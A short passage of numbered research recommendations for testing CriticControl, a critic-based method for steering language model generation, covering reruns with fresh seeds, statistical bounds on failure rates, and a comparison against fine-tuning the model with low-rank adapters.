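5. Train the critic again with different random seeds and fresh rollouts, which Kim and colleagues did not report doing for CriticControl. Three successful runs are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 63%, and ten with one of 26%. Stop if any run produces text that the judge rates below the unsteered model's, until the cause is clear.

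6. Train the language model itself on the same reward, for example with low-rank adapters, and give it the same tuning budget and the same judge. The trained model needs no critic during generation, so a tie favours it. Stop if it matches the steered model and nobody needs to change the reward or its strength from one request to the next.
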